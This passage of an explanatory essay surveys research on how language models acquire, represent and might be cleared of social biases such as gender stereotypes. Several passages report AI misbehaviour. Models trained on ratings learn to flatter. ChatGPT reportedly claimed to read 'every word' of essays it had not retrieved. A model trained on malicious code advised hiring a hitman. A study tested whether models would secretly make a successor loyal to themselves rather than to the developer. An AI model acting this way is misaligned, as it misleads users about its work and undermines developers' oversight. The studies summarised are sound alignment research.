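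Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that this octopus had read very little. They argue that after 20 years of tapping a transatlantic internet cable, it might well give useful advice about bears, though it still couldn't recognise one. Current assistants can give sensible advice about bear attacks, which supports their objection. But many of these assistants were also trained on pictures and rewards, so they aren't a clean test of an argument about text prediction alone.

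Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that a language model "has no will or intent of its own" and that the person using it usually supplies the intent. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue that a model can still write so well because much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, so it can reproduce that meaning without having a mind. Stereotypes are common patterns too, and a model can learn them in the same way.

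Bender, Gebru and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" because the models combine words according to probability without intending to communicate anything. Readers make sense of a stranger's writing by imagining who wrote it and why, and they do the same with a model's output. Bender and colleagues worry that this habit makes people too ready to trust the output, which then spreads the dominant views in the training text.

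### Reasons to withhold or correct an association

A speaker's intention matters for bias because it can give them a reason to reject the first word that comes to mind. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite research in which BERT, an early language model, linked phrases about disability with negative words. The same research found that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often.

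A person who reads the news may also come to associate the diagnosis with crime, but can correct for this by reasoning that reporters often mention a diagnosis only after a crime. The person may also have a friend with the diagnosis who doesn't fit the stereotype, or may avoid voicing the association so as not to hurt that friend. Pretraining pushes a model towards keeping the association because it helps the model predict the news. The model can also learn to write the correction, since advocacy groups publish it, but may then do so mainly in text that resembles an advocacy group's website.

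People can also change their habits quickly. Someone who learns at lunch that a word offends a colleague can stop using it that afternoon. A model's learned frequencies stay the same until developers train it again, although an instruction in the prompt can change its output. Bender, Gebru and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that systems built on language models preserve older attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk.

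Having intentions doesn't make people fair. The landlord knew exactly what he wanted to communicate, and a propagandist chooses biased words on purpose. A model can reproduce the landlord's contempt without feeling any. The missing intention therefore explains why a base model lacks one of the checks that sometimes stop people from expressing a bias, but not where the bias comes from.

### Inferring the writer's goals

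Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, replies that a model can learn about intentions from text because intentions helped to produce it. In his simplified account, a writer has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms a communicative intention *I*, and produces an utterance *U*:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p(I\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p(U\mid I)$$

The training text contains only *U*, but a model that can work out something about *B*, *D* and *I* from the start of a document will predict the rest better. For instance, an author who offers evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs.

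Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even though they contained contradictions. He trained a small network to predict the articles without author labels. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

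That is about as well as anyone could do if each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets then has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five statements from the same set and looking like a more consistent author. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so the best possible guess is wrong in 1 case in 48, or about 2%.

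The network could also imitate a particular type of author. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type. Without that starting state, it wrote like each type about a third of the time. Because the network's articles contradict one another, Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent with beliefs, but that it can act like any of the agents whose writing it was trained on.

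A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. The unit predicted whether ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen the ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In another study, researchers asked GPT-3 questions that people often answer wrongly online. It answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after examples of conspiracy theories.

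This is good evidence against the claim that models learn nothing about why people write. But a model that recognises a bigoted author can continue the text in a more convincingly bigoted way, so recognising authors doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Professor Smith's answers were still wrong 42% of the time. A prompt can make a model write like someone who wants to tell the truth, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge to do so.

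### What writers' habits reveal about meaning

Writers' habits may also contain information about what sentences mean. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, if writers followed certain rules, a model with perfect probabilities would contain enough information to identify entailments.

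Their simplest case is a speaker who picks true sentences at random. After "I have two cats", this speaker is as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are certain to be true. In the opposite order the probabilities differ, since some people with a cat have only one. For speakers who follow Grice, trading information against effort, the proof shows that *x* entails *y* exactly when

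$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where the dollar sign marks the end of the text. The left side compares how often *y* follows *x* with how often the writer stops after *x*. The right side makes the same comparison for a writer who has just said *y*. If the two sides are equal, saying *y* after *x* is as redundant as saying it twice. (A later correction notes that the test can also be fooled by rare pairs that almost contradict each other.)

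Running this test by counting phrases would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and that testing ten-word sentences would require ten million times as many. A language model might avoid this problem by estimating the probabilities of sentences that nobody has written.

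In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could use the probabilities that language models give to sentences to detect when one sentence entails another. The test assumes that writers avoid stating what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be less probable. Across models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, it identified entailments better than chance, and it generally worked better in models that were better at predicting text. But on ordinary sentences, the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others, the opposite of what the test assumes. Only some special cases, such as sentences that differed in "and" and "or", matched the assumption.

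The team then looked for redundancy in real writing. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Under the team's assumptions, writers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 20,000. In one example, a reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Of the examples the team examined, 44% repeated an earlier point and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

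The theory did not account for people repeating themselves for emphasis or stating conclusions after explaining their reasons. The models seem to have learned these habits from the text. This explanation of the reversal is still tentative, and errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused it. Even a perfect result would show only that a model had learned how sentences relate to one another. Knowing that "she is an engineer" entails "some engineers are women" doesn't determine how often a model will write about women engineers.

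### Planning ahead in verse

A model produces one token at a time, but its internal calculations can involve words that come much later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before starting a line of verse, the model had already identified words that could rhyme at the end, and these affected how it wrote the whole line.

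Anthropic, Claude's developer, gives an example in its account for general readers. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal representation of "rabbit" before Claude began the line, it ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

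The experiment is strong evidence of planning because changing the planned word changed the rest of the line. It also shows that training on next-token prediction can produce something a little like Levelt's message, which exists before the words that express it. However, *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across more models, points out that rhyming requires only limited planning and that much simpler programs have done it.

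Planning to end a line on "rabbit" also doesn't give a model a reason to write a poem. For bias, planning may mean that a model sometimes makes an engineer male before it reaches the pronoun, so "he" reflects that earlier choice. The verse experiments didn't test this.

### Knowing what a user wants and acting on it

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether models can recognise a user's intention and whether they act on it. In each test, someone shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages came in pairs with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One message opened with a sentence like "I'm proud of this one", from someone who wanted recognition, and the other opened with a request for blunt criticism.

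Kwon trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before it replied. The classifier identified the sender's intention perfectly in all six models, even when the opening's wording was new to it. A classifier that used only the words in the message did no better than chance. Accuracy was 99% in two base models, so the ability came from pretraining. When the sender only hinted at the intention, by calling the object a birthday present or saying it would go in a portfolio, accuracy was 87–95%, compared with 65% from the words alone.

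The models' replies were less reliable. The table shows how often they avoided offering feedback to people who wanted only recognition, before and after Kwon changed the model's internal state in the direction of that intention:

| Model | Normal replies | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
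| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, information about the user's wishes was present but often didn't determine the reply. Telling Qwen2.5 3B to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered its score from 65% to 45%, while a more explicit instruction raised it to 93%.

In the two smaller Qwen models, changing the internal state also cut feedback to people who had asked for criticism, from roughly 80% of replies to about 10%. Kwon presents evidence that the change did more than suppress feedback in general, but this side effect makes it less certain that the models were using the intention as a person would. The evidence is also limited because the messages were mostly templates and the models were small.

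Kwon didn't study slurs, but a model might similarly contain the information that a historian is quoting a slur from a sign and still respond as if the historian had insulted someone. To developers who tested only its replies, this would look like a failure to recognise the quotation, and they might try to fix the wrong problem.

### Whether output needs an intention to mean something

If models lack communicative intentions, it may seem wrong to call their output false or insulting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend that conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing it is an animal. Everyone else sees a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, so her intention must determine which meaning "bat" had. They argue that all words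 depend on speakers' intentions in some way, and conclude that a model's words have no meaning because it has no such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that words need them to have meaning. A person who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false, because "rats" keeps its usual meaning even though the speaker never intended to use the word. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed the message.

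On one account, a word gets its meaning from the conventions of a language and from a history of use that connects it with earlier speakers. A model learns words from text written by people who belong to that history, and its internal processes select those words when it writes. The account's proponents compare this to a chess program, whose output counts as chess moves even if the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

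The examples about misspeaking are persuasive, though they involve people who normally have intentions, and Sita's bat is still a difficulty for any view that leaves intentions out. For bias, the two views differ little in practice. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can acquire true beliefs from a model's output, and readers can presumably acquire false ones in the same way. If a chatbot writes that women can't be engineers, Stone and Stojnić can say directly that the sentence is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that readers will take it to express something false, but on either view the company that published the sentence is still responsible for it.

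### Goals from reinforcement learning

Most of these arguments concern systems trained to predict text or to please raters. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model makes an attempt and receives a reward for the result. The basic methods adjust the model's parameters in these directions:

$$\text{pretraining: } \nabla\log p(x)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } (R-b)\,\nabla\log p(y)$$

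In pretraining, *x* is text from the training collection, and the adjustment makes it more probable. In reinforcement learning, *y* is the model's own attempt, *R* is its reward and *b* is the average reward for such attempts. The adjustment makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above average and less probable if it is below, whether or not a person would have written anything similar. Agents trained this way can work towards a result over hundreds of steps, changing their approach when something fails.

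A task can therefore reward a model for checking an association. Suppose an agent writes short biographies and gets a reward of 1 for the correct pronoun. Looking at the person's web page always reveals the answer but costs 0.05 of the reward. These are the average rewards in two trades:

| Men in the trade | Always write "he" | Look it up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

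Training would teach the agent to check in the first trade and to guess in the second, where it would call every woman "he". A developer could change this by increasing the penalty for a mistake or making the check easier. If the agent's job is to write software, and pronouns don't affect whether the program works, the reward gives it no reason to change the pronouns it uses.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that rewards give chatbots communicative intentions. A reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that its scores consistently favour expressing one idea over another. It might give higher scores to texts that contain the word "yes". Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and suggests P. The chatbot replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right, and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. They also draw on philosophers who hold that an intention is a commitment. Someone who intends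 to take the train stops considering flights, whereas a system that maximises reward may have no such commitment. In their view, adding reasoning steps or search results doesn't solve the problem, because the same reward model still guides the choice of output.

This argument is strongest for models trained on people's preferences. A model rewarded when its program runs isn't rewarded for agreeable words, and an agent that returns to its plan after an obstacle shows something like commitment, at least in its behaviour. But wanting a program to run isn't the same as wanting to tell somebody something. An agent that can finish its task only if a colleague sends a missing file comes closer, because its reward depends on making the colleague understand what it needs. On Grice's account of communication, though, a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the speaker's intention, and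 getting the file doesn't show that the agent has an intention of that kind.

Rewards can also create new incentives for a model to distort. Stone and Stojnić note that raters often prefer a reply that supports their mistaken belief. Models trained on such ratings learn to flatter. An agent rewarded for sales would have a similar incentive to exaggerate, even if its training text were perfectly balanced.

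### Representing, imitating and having a motive

A model *represents* a motive when its internal state contains information about what someone wants. Kwon's classifier detected this kind of information. Similarly, the sentiment unit in the network trained on Amazon reviews tracked whether the writer meant to praise or criticise a product. In both cases the motive belongs to the user or an imagined author, and the model can represent it without having it, just as a detective can know why a thief stole a painting without wanting the painting.

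A model *imitates* a motive when it writes what a person with that motive would write. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. According to Stone and Stojnić, it called one of them "stunning" and later said it was reading "every word", though it hadn't retrieved the text. It wrote what an encouraging editor might write, but without the reading that gives an editor's encouragement its value.

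*Having* a motive is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires consciousness or a mind. A more modest test is whether a goal keeps guiding behaviour when the usual words no longer help achieve it. An agent that tries an unusual repair because the standard one didn't fix the program meets this test better than a model that continues an inspiring speech. Reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common, so the claim that models have no goals of their own is less convincing for current agents than it was for base models in 2021.

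Suppose the historian asks an assistant to edit the chapter about the landlord's sign. An assistant that represents the historian's purpose has the information it needs to keep the quotation unchanged, but it may still delete the slur. One that imitates careful historians will probably handle the chapter well, but may still write abuse when a prompt resembles an abusive forum. An assistant with a lasting goal of treating people fairly would keep the quotation in the chapter and refuse to write abuse in response to the forum prompt. To find out whether a model has such a goal, researchers would have to test it in many settings unlike its training data, including some where using a stereotype would help it finish its task.

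## Whether biased output is unavoidable

If stereotypes enter a model early in pretraining and often survive later training, perhaps no developer can get rid of them. Resnik defends that conclusion in his position paper, which the journal *Computational Linguistics* published in September 2025. In his view biased output isn't a bug, because a model that produces it is doing what its developers designed it to do. The argument has four steps:

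1. Developers train a language model to approximate the distribution of human text as closely as possible.
2. Prejudice helps produce that text. A model that approximates the text so well has probably captured much of the thinking behind it, and "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks".
3. The model has no basis for separating what is true by definition, what merely happens to be true, and what is true but wrong to act on.
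4. Later training therefore can't reliably remove the harmful part and leave the rest.

To illustrate the third step, Resnik sets the two guesses about nurses' clothes beside a statement about what the word means:

| Statement | Why it is true | Acceptable to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses are healthcare workers | The meaning of the word | Yes |
| A nurse probably wears blue at work | Current custom | Yes |
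| A nurse probably wears a dress to a formal occasion | Most nurses are women | Often not |

"Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of who has usually done the job. Pretraining rewards a model for learning both patterns. Models also connect words that rarely appear together. In Resnik's example, a model can link *Les Misérables* and the Battle of Thermopylae because writers use "outnumbered" about both. If a stereotype rests on many indirect links like this, deleting explicit statements of it from the training data won't stop a model from learning it.

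### Definitions and stereotypes inside a model

Resnik admits he has no proof of the third step, and ordinary text does contain some of the information a model would need. People write about male nurses, but hardly anyone writes about nurses who have nothing to do with health care. Female doctors also complain in print that strangers mistake them for nurses. A model that can predict those complaints has learned something about the norm as well as the stereotype.

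Models seem to learn a lot about social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in Americans' collective judgements of everyday behaviour, and were more accurate than nearly any individual's. Some of that ability may come from post-training. A model that can predict a norm may still not follow it, and a norm can be unfair even if most people approve of it.

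In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the distinction inside Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. They used prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", and "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" is a stereotype. For each type of prompt, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped words also worked perfectly when the clue was a pronoun.

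They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped predictions. These are the average probabilities before and after, in per cent:

| Prompt | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped ("nurse") | 67.7 → 47.0 | 28.9 → 23.8 | 3.4 → 29.2 |
| Factual ("sister") | 91.5 → 79.9 | 7.2 → 12.4 | 1.3 → 7.8 |

The stereotyped predictions lost 21 points and the factual ones lost 12, so the two kinds of prediction don't depend on exactly the same neurons. But the model did become less sure that a sister is female, and a bias test with only stereotyped prompts would miss this and count the result as a success.

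Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to remove the stereotypes and keep the facts. Their method edits a model's parameters to erase signals that correlate with stereotypes, while sparing those that correlate strongly enough with factual gender. To measure the result, they took *y*, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after a given word, and fitted

$$y=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

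where *x*ₛ and *x*_f are human ratings of how male the word is by stereotype and by definition. In Llama 3 8B, the influence of stereotypes (*a*ₛ) fell by 47% and that of factual gender (*a*_f) by 37%. A similar method without the protection cut them by 68% and 53%, so in this model the protection mostly made the edit gentler. The edited model also lost two to four points on science questions. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that factual gender would survive intact under certain conditions, but they doubt that real models meet them.

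The claim of "no basis" therefore looks too strong, at least for separating definitions from stereotypes. But the two overlap enough inside these models that nobody has a clean way to separate them. Neither study tested the difference between blue clothes and dresses, where both statements are true but only one is wrong to act on.

### What the objective forces

Pretraining favours matching human text, but the systems people use also have a prompt, a sampling rule and usually some post-training, any of which can move the output away from that text. GPT-2 XL put men in most of its stories about workers, while the newer models Chen and colleagues tested favoured women.

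Resnik replies that preference training penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which ties it to the biased original. For a bias that somebody has noticed, this is a weak obstacle. Suppose a model makes 80% of its fictional engineers men. Moving it to an even split adds a divergence of

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.32\text{ bits}$$

per story, if nothing else in the story changes. That is a small price for one choice in a text of several hundred words. The penalty matters more when a correction requires many changes at once.

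Resnik's other objections are harder to answer. Raters are few, and their own biases replace those of the millions of people who wrote the text. Norms can also change faster than developers release models, as the norm of shaking hands did within weeks in the pandemic. Training can also have effects that nobody intended. Resnik cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write malicious code, and one of the models then advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. He compares correcting a model to squeezing a balloon, which bulges in one place when pressed in another. These problems, together with the covert bias that remains in some assistants after post-training, are good reason to doubt any guarantee of fair output, but they don't show that developers can't make the output much fairer.

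Resnik also limits his claim to general-purpose models that learn from a huge, mostly unselected sample of text, with no other evidence about the world. His argument doesn't cover models whose developers deliberately change the training text.

### Changing or labelling the text

The obvious change is to delete the offensive parts, though filters also remove harmless writing about minorities, and whole collections of filtered text have had mixed effects on bias scores. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran more controlled tests. Training BERT takes over 500 hours of processor time, so they used a relative that learns from 100 million words in about 30 hours. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and performance with tests of grammar and basic knowledge:

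| Change to the text | Stereotype score | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then nearly normal |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences (about 3%) | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite those sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Swap references to gender and race at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

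Two control runs make the results more convincing. Adding random duplicates instead of gender-swapped copies hurt performance as much but barely reduced bias. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences also hurt performance as much but did not reduce bias as much. The rewriting may have had so little effect because it introduced Llama's own biases into the text.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that better performance went with more bias across 16 standard models, with a correlation of 0.75, which fits Resnik's argument. But random swapping both improved performance and reduced bias. The model was presumably still matching its training text, though swapping had changed that text from what people wrote. Swapping may not work in a large model that writes stories, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend their small models only for finding methods worth testing at full scale.

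Another approach keeps the bad text and labels it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had a classifier score every sentence for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then started its output with the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labelled text perfectly will write a sentence *w* with probability

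$$P(w\mid\text{good})\;\propto\;P(w)\,P(\text{good}\mid w)$$

Training a 124-million-parameter model on text with markers for toxicity cut its average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the markers only for the last half or tenth of training worked less well. The model trained with markers predicted the last word of a passage as well as an ordinary model, but its writing was less varied. Its replies kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, though it gave far fewer bad replies than the ordinary model. The toxicity scores may overstate the method's benefit, because the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the output.

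By the same formula, a label leaves an 80/20 split between male and female engineers unchanged if the classifier assigns it at the same rate to sentences about each. Changing the split requires a label that correlates with the engineers' gender, such as the source of each document. If 40% of the engineers in one magazine's articles are women, a model that has learned the magazine's label can match that proportion.

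*Safety Pretraining* (2025) labels unsafe training passages by scattering a warning marker through them. When the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker.

### Adding good examples and keeping bad ones

Developers can also add documents that show the behaviour they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for the conduct of AI systems rather than for social bias. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions, such as training its successor to follow the developer's goals or secretly making it loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, in per cent. The added documents covered the situations in the first column but not those in the second:

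| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| 1% added about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| 1% added about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't described, so good behavior can generalize from training too. After all four models received the same post-training, and when they were instructed to behave well, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

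The method lowered average performance on seven standard benchmarks by at most four percentage points. It also required millions of generated documents, and each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. However, adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea by putting the desired assistant itself into the pretraining text.

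It isn't clear how well this would work on stereotypes. The documents described AIs making the same kind of choice that the test then offered, but a stereotype about engineers can affect a story, a translation or a hiring decision, and the story may have no AI characters.

Removing all the bad text may even be a mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. These are toxicity scores out of 100, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets:

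| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment more effective. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so the fairest comparison is between settings with a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity score of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 19.8 at 2.88. The benefit of steering shrank when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

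Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity mixed with other concepts, so suppressing it harms them too, and that more examples give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model's internal state. Consistent with this, simple classifiers recognised toxic passages slightly better from the internal state of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of a model trained without it. Tice and colleagues found something similar: after post-training, their model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the model trained without them.

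This doesn't contradict Trhlik and colleagues, who deleted toxic sentences and measured stereotypes without treating the model afterward. A developer who plans to release a base model has more reason to delete such text than one who will train it further. Whether keeping *stereotyped* text makes stereotypes easier to remove is a separate question, and the entanglement of "nurse" and "sister" in Llama makes it worth testing.

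### Correcting towards what

All these methods need a target. Gender-swapped copies are meant to produce an even split, and a toxicity classifier is built to favor whatever its makers considered polite. Some of Resnik's early readers objected that no view is neutral, so correction only replaces one bias with another, and he has some sympathy with this objection. Leaving the text alone isn't neutral either, since it keeps the proportions that publishers, crawlers and filters happened to produce.

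A model cannot both match the facts about the US military draft, an example from Wang and colleagues, and treat the sexes alike, because the law applies only to men. Gender-swapped training text would encourage the wrong answer, since every sentence saying that the draft applies to men would be paired with one saying that it applies to women. In the example of the nurses at the party, however, the model should ignore sex, even though the statistics favour guessing that the woman is the nurse.

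Resnik's own definition of harmful bias can handle both cases. It compares a model's output *o* when it uses all its information about an input, *r*, with its output when it leaves out whatever would be wrong to use, *r*′:

$$D\big(P(o\mid r)\,\|\,P(o\mid r')\big)$$

A result of zero means the forbidden information made no difference. (The published formula takes the inverse, presumably by mistake, since that would give the worst score to a model that ignored the forbidden information.) Sex is forbidden information at the party but not in the question about the draft. The formula can't determine which information is forbidden, so somebody has to decide what belongs in *r*′ for each use.

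Assistants often treat everyone alike when they should not. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions where groups should sometimes be treated differently, and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. In tests of ten models on four benchmarks, models did better when they had to identify the differences before deciding. If that explanation is right, it may be possible to fix this part of the problem by making better use of what models know, without changing their training text.

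Correcting a model's biases can also introduce new ones. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bias towards socially approved choices, which it attributes to alignment training. The bias was smaller when models predicted another person's choice than when they played that person. This bias is an error for a researcher using a model to forecast what people will do, but someone asking for advice may prefer it.

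The same techniques can promote values that people dispute. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses added documents to teach models compassion for animals, which some users would welcome and others would call a bias. Resnik wants developers to explain the moral reasoning behind such choices and to consult people who study language and prejudice, because a few technologists now decide for everyone, often based on an informal idea of harm.
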